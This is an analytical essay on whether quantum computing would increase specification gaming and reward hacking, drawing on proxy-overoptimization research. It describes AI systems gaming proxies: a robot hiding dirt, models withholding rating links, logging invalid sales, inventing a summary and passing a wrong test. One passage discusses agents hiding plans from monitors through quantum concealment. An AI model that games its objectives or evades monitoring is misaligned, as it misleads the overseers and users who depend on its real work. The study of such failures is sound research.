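# Would realistic quantum speedups increase specification gaming?

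## Specification gaming, quantum computers and the argument that connects them

Specification gaming happens when an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. When the objective is a reward signal, researchers usually call it reward hacking. A quantum computer calculates using the rules of quantum physics, and on some problems it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary, or "classical", computer. Developers improve AI systems by searching for behavior that scores well, but the scores are imperfect. The worry is that a quantum computer, by searching faster, might find more behavior that scores well for the wrong reasons.

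### A cleaning robot and its sensor

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a grid of 25 cells in which gaming can happen. Four cells are dirty and one holds a disposal bin. A simulated robot can move one cell at a time, vacuum, or lay a rug over the dirt beneath it. It can carry only one unit of dirt, which it disposes of at the bin. A cheap sensor counts the cells where it detects no dirt, and it can't detect dirt under a rug. The count starts at 20 and can rise to 24.

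The sensor's count is the proxy, the measure that training pushes up. The true objective is what the designer wants, which is dirt in the bin. Each delivery is worth one point, up to a maximum of four, and the robot never receives this score as a training signal. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high proxy scores. Osei's was a deep Q-network, a small neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring.

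After 500 practice episodes of 40 steps each, the robot reached a proxy score of 23 out of 24 but delivered nothing. It laid a rug twice and most likely cleared the third cell by picking up dirt that it never took to the bin. (Osei's tally credits it with a gain of two, which does not fit a rise from 20 to 23.) The sensor was no help because it scored hiding dirt and delivering it almost equally. Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that always hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and zero on the true objective, while the one that always delivered it averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

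A weak optimizer was enough to produce this gaming. Using the rug takes a single action, which a robot acting at random will soon try. An honest delivery requires the robot to reach the dirt, pick it up, find the bin and drop it in, and a robot that has just started learning rarely completes all of those steps by accident. The gaming therefore happened because the exploit was easy to find, and since true performance was already zero, a stronger optimizer could hardly have made it worse.

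Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode still holding dirt, and mixed demonstrations of honest cleaning into the training. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two units out of four, with the same proxy score of 23. Both robots trained on one fixed layout, so the experiment shows that this kind of gaming can arise and that a targeted penalty can remove it, but not how common either outcome is.

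The same terms apply to much larger systems. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes optimizers that change a language model's weights from those that select among its outputs and those that rewrite its standing instructions. All three can exploit a faulty score. In one production system the paper describes, an automatic rewrite of a prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The rewrite had picked up words that the judge tended to approve. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at doing so did not change.

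### Why a quantum computer does not try every answer at once

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they can be negative as well as positive. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability of seeing that outcome when someone measures the qubit. A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, so 20 qubits have just over a million. A state in which more than one string has a nonzero amplitude is called a superposition.

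One operation can update all 2ⁿ amplitudes, which gave rise to the popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. But measurement returns only one string and destroys the superposition. Suppose the million strings represent candidate behaviors, and the machine has computed the proxy score of each in superposition. Measuring it then gives one behavior, picked at random, along with its score. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* points out that a person who wanted a random answer could have picked one without the machine.

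Quantum computers are useful because of interference, which means that amplitudes can cancel. The smallest example needs one qubit and one standard operation, the Hadamard gate. If the qubit starts as 0, the gate gives both outcomes an amplitude of 1/√2, so measuring it would be like tossing a fair coin. If the qubit starts as 1, the gate gives outcome 0 an amplitude of 1/√2 and outcome 1 an amplitude of −1/√2. Suppose the gate acts twice on a qubit that starts as 0, with no measurement in between. The two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two contributions to the amplitude of 0 are both +1/2, which add up to 1. The qubit therefore always reads 0, whereas tossing a fair coin a second time would still give a random result.

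A quantum algorithm arranges many such cancellations so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to right answers build up. The designer has to do this without knowing the right answer. This works extremely well for factoring large numbers, because the problem has a mathematical structure that an algorithm can exploit. It helps much less when searching through possibilities with no known structure, where Grover's algorithm, the standard method, still needs about √N steps to search N possibilities. In NIST's *Quantum Computing Explained*, the Google researcher Stephen Jordan says that although computing in superposition is a kind of parallel computing, it doesn't permit an efficient brute-force search, because the final measurement extracts only a little information about the results.

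Theorists usually measure such algorithms by the number of queries they make. A query is one evaluation of the function being searched or learned. For an AI developer, that might mean running a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which outputs people would prefer) on one output, or running a set of software tests on one program. A coherent query evaluates the function on a superposition of inputs, which requires the whole function to run as a reversible quantum circuit. Counting queries lets theorists prove exact theorems, but it leaves out how long each query takes, and on small problems a quantum computer can easily be slower and more expensive than a classical one.

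### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that quantum computers would make specification gaming substantially worse. It has four premises.

1. Stronger optimization of a flawed proxy produces more gaming.
2. Quantum algorithms greatly speed up the search and learning that AI uses.
3. The speedup survives on real machines and with real proxies.
4. What the speedup adds is large beside the progress of classical computing.

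The conclusion follows only if all the premises hold. Even if the first three held without exception, a developer who could get the same boost by waiting a year for better ordinary chips would have little reason to fear a quantum computer in particular.

Premise 1 concerns AI alone and has plenty of support in general terms. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward signals are compressed versions of what people care about, which leaves them open to exploitation, and the risk grows directly with a model's capabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also claims that reward hacking becomes more likely and more severe as capabilities grow, and compares it to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new cases.

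Wahi is rightly more careful, since proxy errors don't always cause harm. If the proxy is a sensor that always reads three points too high, it scores every outcome wrongly but still ranks them correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm, however strong the optimization. An error matters when it favors bad behavior that the optimizer can reach. The premise therefore requires more than an imperfect proxy. It requires errors that become more rewarding to exploit, or easier to reach, as optimization grows stronger.

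The word "greatly" in premise 2 also needs scrutiny. An exponential speedup would make some infeasible searches routine. A quadratic speedup (about √N queries where a classical computer needs about N) cuts a million queries to roughly a thousand, but that gain is less impressive once the resources needed for each query are counted, which is the subject of premise 3. A reward model can be a very large neural network, and running one coherently on a quantum computer is a different task from running it on a graphics chip.

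### What researchers have said

Few people have written about quantum computing and AI alignment together. The most direct treatment is Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Moreno's *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research* (2019). They advise alignment researchers to think of a quantum computer as a black-box accelerator, a device that only makes known kinds of computation faster. They based this on quantum computing's record. It had produced faster solutions to problems that people had already stated precisely, but they knew of no case where it had shown anyone how to state a problem. They thought alignment researchers were still trying to state theirs. They expected a "compute overhang", a sudden surplus of computing power for existing methods, without a matching increase in insight.

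On that view, quantum computing affects gaming only through how much optimization it makes feasible. Sevilla and Moreno worry that algorithms once too slow to be useful might become practical, and that extra compute will favor methods that are more opaque or less safe. In principle, a developer with abundant compute can rely on brute-force search for a high score and understand less about what the search finds. In *Quantum Computing*, a longer report for philanthropic funders, Sevilla also writes that quantum advances might raise the risk of unaligned systems to the extent that growth in compute makes AI more opaque. He thought the most likely outcome was a quadratic speedup for general optimization, and he recommended against funding object-level research in quantum computing for philanthropic reasons.

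The 2019 paper also considers monitoring a system while it runs. Nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer during a computation, so a tripwire that inspects an agent's internal state for signs of reward hacking might fail if part of the agent is quantum. Sevilla and Moreno note that a misaligned agent might find it easier to hide its plans with ordinary encryption, but that quantum concealment may turn out to be much more powerful. It would also look less suspicious, since the agent might be using a superposition only for speed. They still gave the problem low priority, because most alignment research at the time dealt with designing an agent's incentives rather than monitoring it. They also say that quantum computing might help an overseer, who could use it to generate rewards that an agent without a quantum computer could not predict and so could not easily hack.

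A later commenter on the paper doubted that Grover's algorithm was the right thing to worry about. The commenter expected more from quantum annealing, which lets a physical system settle toward a low-energy state that encodes a good solution, and suggested asking what machine learning would look like with very fast optimization over a few hundred or a few thousand bits. A co-author replied that annealing is essentially a relative of Grover's algorithm, and that he would be surprised by much more than a quadratic gain outside contrived problems. He added that even the quadratic gain shrinks when many quantum processors share the work. The two disagreed about premise 2, but both assumed that any effect on alignment would come through speed.

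Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, expect far more, predicting that quantum computing and AI will merge by the time AI is a hundred years old. Maria Spiropulu is a physicist at Caltech and cofounder of a quantum networking company, and Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, so both have a professional stake in that prediction. Their most general argument is that information has to be stored in matter, the laws of physics determine which operations can be performed on it, and the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set of operations available. They also say that quantum computers can reach equally good solutions to many optimization problems in quadratically fewer steps than classical computers, and sometimes in exponentially fewer.

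Spiropulu and Neven's caveats bring their essay closer to Sevilla and Moreno than its headline suggests. They write that speedups beyond quadratic are established only for very specific optimization problems, and that Grover's quadratic gain appears only at long running times. The exponential saving they describe for training neural networks depends on quantum random access memory (QRAM), a device that would let a quantum computer read stored data in superposition. They call large-scale QRAM "still aspirational". Their essay can support premise 2 only through its forecast, because the established results it lists are narrower.

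Spiropulu and Neven reason that if one of two AI systems can use a quantum machine to find better solutions to optimization problems, that system is more valuable. This is true if "better" means better by the true objective, which the essay assumes. In Osei's gridworld, a better solution by the sensor's count would be for the robot to cover the last piece of dirt as well.

Others who write about combining AI and quantum computing have mostly considered different risks. The review *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for urgent action on code-breaking, which AI may hasten by improving the design and operation of quantum computers. In a forum comment, Mazeika asked what a superintelligence could do with a quantum computer and remarked that few people were discussing the question.

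### Is a design safe if it depends on limited compute?

Sevilla and Moreno claim that an agent isn't really safe if its safety rests on the assumption that it will never get exponentially more computing power. If they are right, the four premises have little practical importance. A quantum computer could then expose an existing fault in a design but could not make a safe design unsafe, so alignment researchers should fix the fault without worrying about the hardware.

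Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, proposed asking what an AI's code would do if the system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If the answer is something terrible, he would treat that as a bug, however remote the scenario. He compares it to rocket software that crashes when four planets line up. Engineers would fix that software even if the next alignment were a hundred years away, because the crash shows that the program handles some general case wrongly. People are also bad at guessing what an advanced system cannot do, so Yudkowsky wants to use those guesses only as a second line of defense, not as the main basis for safety.

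This is sound advice for designers, but it runs into a mathematical difficulty as a description of the systems people build. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true objective "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. They proved that, over the full range of policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair is hackable unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two gives every policy the same value. A learned reward model will meet neither condition. Requiring that a pair not be hackable would therefore rule out every such model, and could not help a developer choose between a good one and a bad one.

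In small, closed tasks, however, some incomplete rewards can be impossible to game. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. If its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, switching to a different set of rooms can never raise the reward while lowering the true value. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner is worse off.

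Osei's gridworld allows a similar guarantee. Each unit of dirt that adds to the proxy ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's grip, so the gain in proxy score equals the number of deliveries plus the number of gaming events. If the environment blocks all gaming after K events, the number of deliveries must be at least the proxy gain minus K. Osei did not train a robot under this hard limit, but the bound follows from counting, so it holds however the robot found its policy, even if it used a quantum optimizer. The bound could be derived because the world has only 25 cells and its designer could list every way to cheat.

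For open-ended work, such as answering questions or writing software, nobody has such a list. Developers use proxies that are adequate over a limited range of optimization pressure, so they can push behavior some distance from where it started and still get real improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tuning how strongly a system selects its outputs by proxy score, so that it stops at the hacking threshold, the point past which the true objective begins to fall. In his essay *Robustness to scale*, Scott Garrabrant argues for designs that do not depend on an AI being weak, but he concedes that people may have to rely on systems that are not very robust and take care not to push them too far.

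The claim is therefore sound as a standard for design, but it does not settle how quantum computers would affect existing systems, which depends on why a developer stops optimizing. If a developer stops at a measured threshold, a faster machine would reach the same point for less money, and gaming would not increase. A developer who keeps going until the money runs out would get further with a faster machine, perhaps past the point where the proxy is a good guide to the intended goal. In that second case, computing costs have been limiting gaming, probably without anyone intending it.

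The size of the speedup also matters. Sevilla and Moreno wrote about exponentially more compute, but a general quantum search offers only a quadratic gain, even before hardware costs. A proxy that would fail under unlimited optimization might still be adequate under any additional optimization a quantum computer could provide.

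## Optimization pressure and when more of it does harm

Premise 1 is that stronger optimization of a flawed proxy produces more gaming. Testing it requires measuring how strong an optimizer is, which is easiest with best-of-n sampling. In this method, a system draws n outputs from a model, scores them with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model never changes, so the strength of the optimization depends only on n.

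### How far best-of-n moves a model's behavior

Optimization pressure is how far an optimizer moves behavior from a starting distribution toward high proxy scores. Researchers usually measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces output x with probability Q(x) and the optimized system produces it with probability P(x), the divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs. This is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, weighted by how often the optimized system produces it. If every output the optimized system produces is 100 times likelier than before, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms.

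For best-of-n the divergence takes only a short calculation. Replace each output's proxy score by its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of the model's outputs scoring lower. One random draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), or log n + (n − 1) log u, under that new density. The average of log u works out at −1/n, which gives

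KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 100, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or 3.6 nats. With n = 10,000, it is 8.2 nats. A quadratic speedup lets a quantum computer search about n² candidates with n queries. Squaring n doubles log n and leaves the subtracted term close to 1, so a divergence of K becomes about 2K + 1. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7, so the first few nats take few samples, but later ones soon take very many.

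The calculation is exact if the model never produces the same output twice. Much of the earlier literature had treated the formula as exact for language models too, but they choose among a finite set of outputs, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for them it is an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Drawing more samples can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100. They also showed that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. The formula is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1, which may well be true for long answers, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no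 answers.

The density nuⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so best-of-n can make a behavior at most n times as likely. Suppose a model produces an exploit once in a million outputs. Best-of-100 will select it at most once in 10,000 attempts, and best-of-10,000 at most once in 100, even if the proxy gives the exploit the highest possible score.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted the best-known curves relating optimization pressure to true reward, using models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs. They then optimized a language model against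 each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward over the original model was

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The α term represents the benefit of optimization, and the β term represents the damage that accumulates as d grows. In the best-of-n formula, the slope is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/2β, which is called the hacking threshold. The gain there is α²/4β, and any further pressure lowers it. Because the curve is a parabola, the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 10 (1.4 nats), the true reward would return to its starting value at 5.6 nats, or n of about 740. The reinforcement-learning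 curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more slowly.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They advised caution about extrapolating further, because a model that can deliberately manipulate its proxy might break the trend. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization pressure. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

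These curves are averages over many questions, and results on single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the system selected the right answer, a sponge, at n = 10. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy (the sponge had scored 0.23) but −0.34 on the gold model. By n = 30,000 it was selecting a pothole. The gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so it too scored a worse answer higher. The curves therefore measure how far two reward models diverge as optimization pressure increases. As the paper acknowledges, they don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

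KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different optimizers. Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a model can drift in ways unrelated to reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. The shape of the reinforcement-learning curve seems fairly general, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a good fit for methods that learn directly from preference data without training a separate reward model.

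### What the amount of data changes

The 2022 experiments left a gap. More training data made a proxy more robust, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depended on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Suppose the true rewards of different responses are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. If the developer allows a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

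σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K in this formula reproduces the rising part of the 2022 curves, since √K is d. The other term reflects the developer's limited knowledge. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Any optimizer can at most find the best of those 2pM, and the largest of N Gaussian values lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimization brings no more improvement. More data raises the maximum gain only slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons multiplies it by about 1.4.

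To test this, the three researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is convincing evidence that returns to data diminish, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

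This work lets a developer plan when to stop optimizing. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, and exceeding it risks overoptimization. The work also helps explain the falling half of the 2022 curves, which the formula lacks. To show that the ceiling is reachable, Aouad and colleagues constructed a proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward, given the data. Optimizing harder against such a proxy can't lower the expected true reward, so the gain levels off. A proxy that gave every unfamiliar response an average score would behave the same way. Trained reward models extrapolate instead, and sometimes give unfamiliar responses very high scores. Limited data alone would produce only a plateau, so the decline comes from the proxies' overconfidence about unfamiliar responses.

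### Can the true reward turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues stated a theorem in 2025 that, for a broad class of methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking). So if the true reward has risen and then started to fall, stronger optimization will not make it recover. The theorem covers best-of-n, a variant that draws a random number of samples, and exponential tilting, which is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

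The theorem makes three assumptions. First, stronger optimization must shift probability toward higher proxy percentiles, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one always increases with u. Second, the derivative of the log density with respect to optimization strength must be continuous and increase with u. Both conditions hold for best-of-n. Third, the true reward must be bounded.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 49th and 51st proxy percentiles or between percentiles 98.9 and 99.1, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is 0.022 for a single draw and 0.024 for n = 2. It falls to 0.015 at n = 6, rises to 0.074 at n = 100 and is almost zero by n = 1,000, so it changes direction three times. The proof fails because it applies a result about averages of one fixed function to a function that changes with n.

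A narrower version is true. If the average true reward, plotted against proxy percentile, changes direction at most once, then so does the true reward under best-of-n as n increases. This would cover a proxy that is reliable over most of its range and wrong only at the very top. Reward models could plausibly fail this way.

Khalaf and colleagues built such a case from 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except in its top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. A single draw lands in that region 5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 10 draws lands there 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 draws 92%. With about 50 or more draws, a rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response earned about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring one. Setting the rule correctly required a sample of true scores,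 which a developer would have to buy from people or a more expensive model.

### Gaussian errors and heavy-tailed errors

The proxy's most extreme errors largely determine whether the true reward falls. The proxy score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the proxy's error. In the first case, V and X are independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

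High scores then come equally from value and from error, so an output with proxy score u has an expected true value of u/2. The best of 100 outputs has an average proxy score of 3.55 and a true value of 1.77. The best of 10,000 has an average proxy score of 5.45 and a true value of 2.72. Half of the improvement in proxy score is real, and more optimization never does harm. A noisier proxy would only lower the real share. Gao and colleagues proved that this share is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) in general, and concluded that noise of this kind could not explain the decline they had measured.

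The next example keeps V as it is but gives the proxy a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The error is always at least 1, and it exceeds x with probability 1/x². The largest error is typically around 10 among 100 outputs and around 100 among 10,000. The largest true value among 10,000 outputs is only about 3.9, far smaller than the largest error. The output with the highest proxy score is therefore nearly always the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of an output picked at random.

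| Error in the proxy | True value, n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the minimum proxy score for selected outputs eventually returns their average true value to that of the original model. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound as the minimum rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

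Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty proportional to the KL divergence that is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. In the heavy-tailed example, outputs with errors above 1,000 make up one in a million, and their average error is 2,000. A model that produced such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average proxy score by about 20. Its KL divergence would be only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2, and its average true value would not improve. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, some model can reach any average proxy score with an arbitrarily small divergence. Best-of-n can't exploit this loophole, because making those outputs 10,000 times more likely would take at least 10,000 samples.

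They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and its scores looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for strings that would get unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats and raised its average score by only about 0.02. This is good evidence against catastrophic failure in those two models, though no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

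### When large errors attach to poor outputs

The true reward fell in the 2022 experiments, which should not have happened if the reward models had light-tailed errors and such errors are harmless. But the claim that they are harmless assumes that error is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption failed. They also allow that the 2022 reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

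One of the paper's examples shows how much it matters whether the error is independent of the true value. The true value is again Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The proxy is perfectly accurate for outputs with a true value above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre outputs in between, it has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2. The tails are light, and the errors average zero at every level of true value. But outputs with a true value of 3 are rare, and mediocre outputs with a lucky error can easily score as high. Outputs with a proxy score of at least 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, while those with a score of at least 3 average only about 0.34. As the minimum score rises further, the average climbs slowly back toward 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the least luck to score highly. The paper incorrectly says that the average goes to zero in the limit.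 Stronger selection can therefore do harm even when errors have light tails and average zero, and in this example the average true value rises, falls and then rises again as selection gets stronger.

In all these examples the average true value stays above its starting point. It can fall below that point only if the outputs with the largest errors are also worse than average. This happens when whatever earns the extra score also lowers the true value. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will learn to reward length. Selection will then favor answers so long that length has stopped helping, and they report seeing optimized models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They expect errors of this type, on outputs unlike anything in the training data, to account for most of the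 decline they measured.

Premise 1 is therefore true of only some proxies. When errors are unrelated to quality, more optimization pressure is harmless if the errors are light-tailed and wasted if they are heavy-tailed. It does damage when large errors coincide with poor outputs.

### Proxies that no optimizer can game

A proxy that is safe under any amount of optimization pressure would avoid these questions. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no two policies π and π′ satisfy both J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J is the average total reward. They prove that, over the full range of policies, this holds only in trivial cases, where the proxy and true reward rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

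The condition is so hard to meet because policies can act partly at random. The robot that earned reward for only two of three equally important rooms, the attic and the bedroom, could not game that reward when it had to either clean a room or skip it. It can if it is allowed to toss a coin. Cleaning only the kitchen earns no reward and has a true value of 1. Cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails earns an average reward of 0.5 and has an average true value of 0.5. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

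A policy's average reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of those frequencies. If a policy can vary its frequencies freely and two reward functions point in different directions, some small change will always raise its average reward under one and lower it under the other. This remains true among policies that already score well on the proxy. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies can avoid this, because the list leaves gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues showed that every such list has at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions. That result doesn't carry over to a language model, because its probabilities vary continuously.

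*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some reference policy, such as the original model, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. A fall from a peak doesn't count unless the true reward ends up below the reference policy's. The heavy-tailed example doesn't count either, because the true value only returns to its starting point.

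This definition allows a guarantee that depends on pressure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, scale the proxy and the true reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. If their correlation is r and optimization has raised the proxy by G, the true reward must have changed by at least

rG − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²).

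Here χ² (chi-squared) also measures how far behavior has moved. It is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1. For best-of-n it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2.

This bound guarantees that best-of-5 will do at least as well as the original model when the proxy has Gaussian scores and a correlation of 0.5, but it doesn't guarantee this for best-of-6. With a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee holds until n is somewhere between 50 and 60. It eventually ends for any imperfect proxy, because χ² grows in proportion to n while G grows only like √(2 log n).

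Beyond that point, harm is possible but not inevitable. The example with Gaussian value and Gaussian error has a correlation of 0.71, so its guarantee ends at n = 12, yet its true value keeps rising however large n gets. Another proxy with the same correlation could fail soon after n = 12. A developer can find out which kind of proxy they have only by checking heavily selected outputs against the true objective, because both kinds can agree with it equally well on ordinary outputs.

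## Do stronger AI systems game more?

An AI system can be "stronger" in three senses. It can search more with the same model, by drawing more samples or training for more steps. It can use a more capable model, which can devise exploits that a weaker one would miss. Or it can use a model that was rewarded for exploits in training and so tries them more readily. All three often increase together, because developers tend to train their most capable models longest, on tasks that a computer can score. But a faster search algorithm directly changes only the amount of search. It could affect the other two only if a developer used the speedup to train a new model.

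### More search by the same model

In Gao and colleagues' curves, more search against one proxy raises true reward up to a hacking threshold and then lowers it. Wahi uses a worked example to show that the effect of search depends heavily on where the proxy's errors lie. A model has five possible outputs, a to e, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so a single draw is worth 0.31 on average.

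One proxy overrates the two rare outputs, d and e. Best-of-n works well with this proxy at first, reaching a true value of 0.68 at n = 8, mostly by selecting c. By n = 100 the true value is 0.29, slightly worse than a single draw, and it eventually settles at 0.1 because e has the highest proxy score. A second proxy overrates a, the worthless output that the model produces half the time. With this proxy, two draws cut the true value to 0.18, and ten bring it almost to zero.

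Wahi compares best-of-n with stand-ins for two other ways of optimizing a language model. The stand-in for training the model's weights can move probability freely among the outputs. The stand-in for rewriting its prompt can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. With the first proxy, this restriction helps: the prompt method ends at a true value of 0.60, while the weight method rises to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. With the second proxy, the prompt method ends at 0.04. The example is pure arithmetic, so it can't show how often either situation arises in practice, but it rules out a fixed ranking of the three methods by danger. As with Osei's cleaning robot, even a weak optimizer can reach an exploit that is close to what the model already does.

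Language models can also search by reasoning for longer before they answer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested longer reasoning in eight settings, each with an easy way to score well by doing something unwanted. A customer service bot can withhold its rating link from angry customers. A sales agent short of its quota can log an invalid sale. A coding agent can write a program that passes every test, including one the researchers deliberately made wrong. In a data-entry task, the file for one article is empty, and the model can invent a summary because the automated check covers only the format.

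All six models in the comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the effect was weak. The error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with 16,000 tokens of it. Longer reasoning is also an imperfect substitute for more samples, since a model can use the extra time to reconsider an exploit as well as to find one.

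### More capable models

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) is the classic evidence that more capable agents game more. They trained agents on faulty rewards in four simulated environments and varied the size of the agents' neural networks, their training time, the precision of their actions and the quality of their observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, but the designers cared about commuting time. Larger networks learned to hold a car back on an on-ramp so that cars already on the highway could keep moving fast.

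Sudden drops make it harder for a developer to see a decline coming and stop in time. Pan and colleagues counted training time as a form of capability, so their general finding applies to more search as well as to more capable agents.

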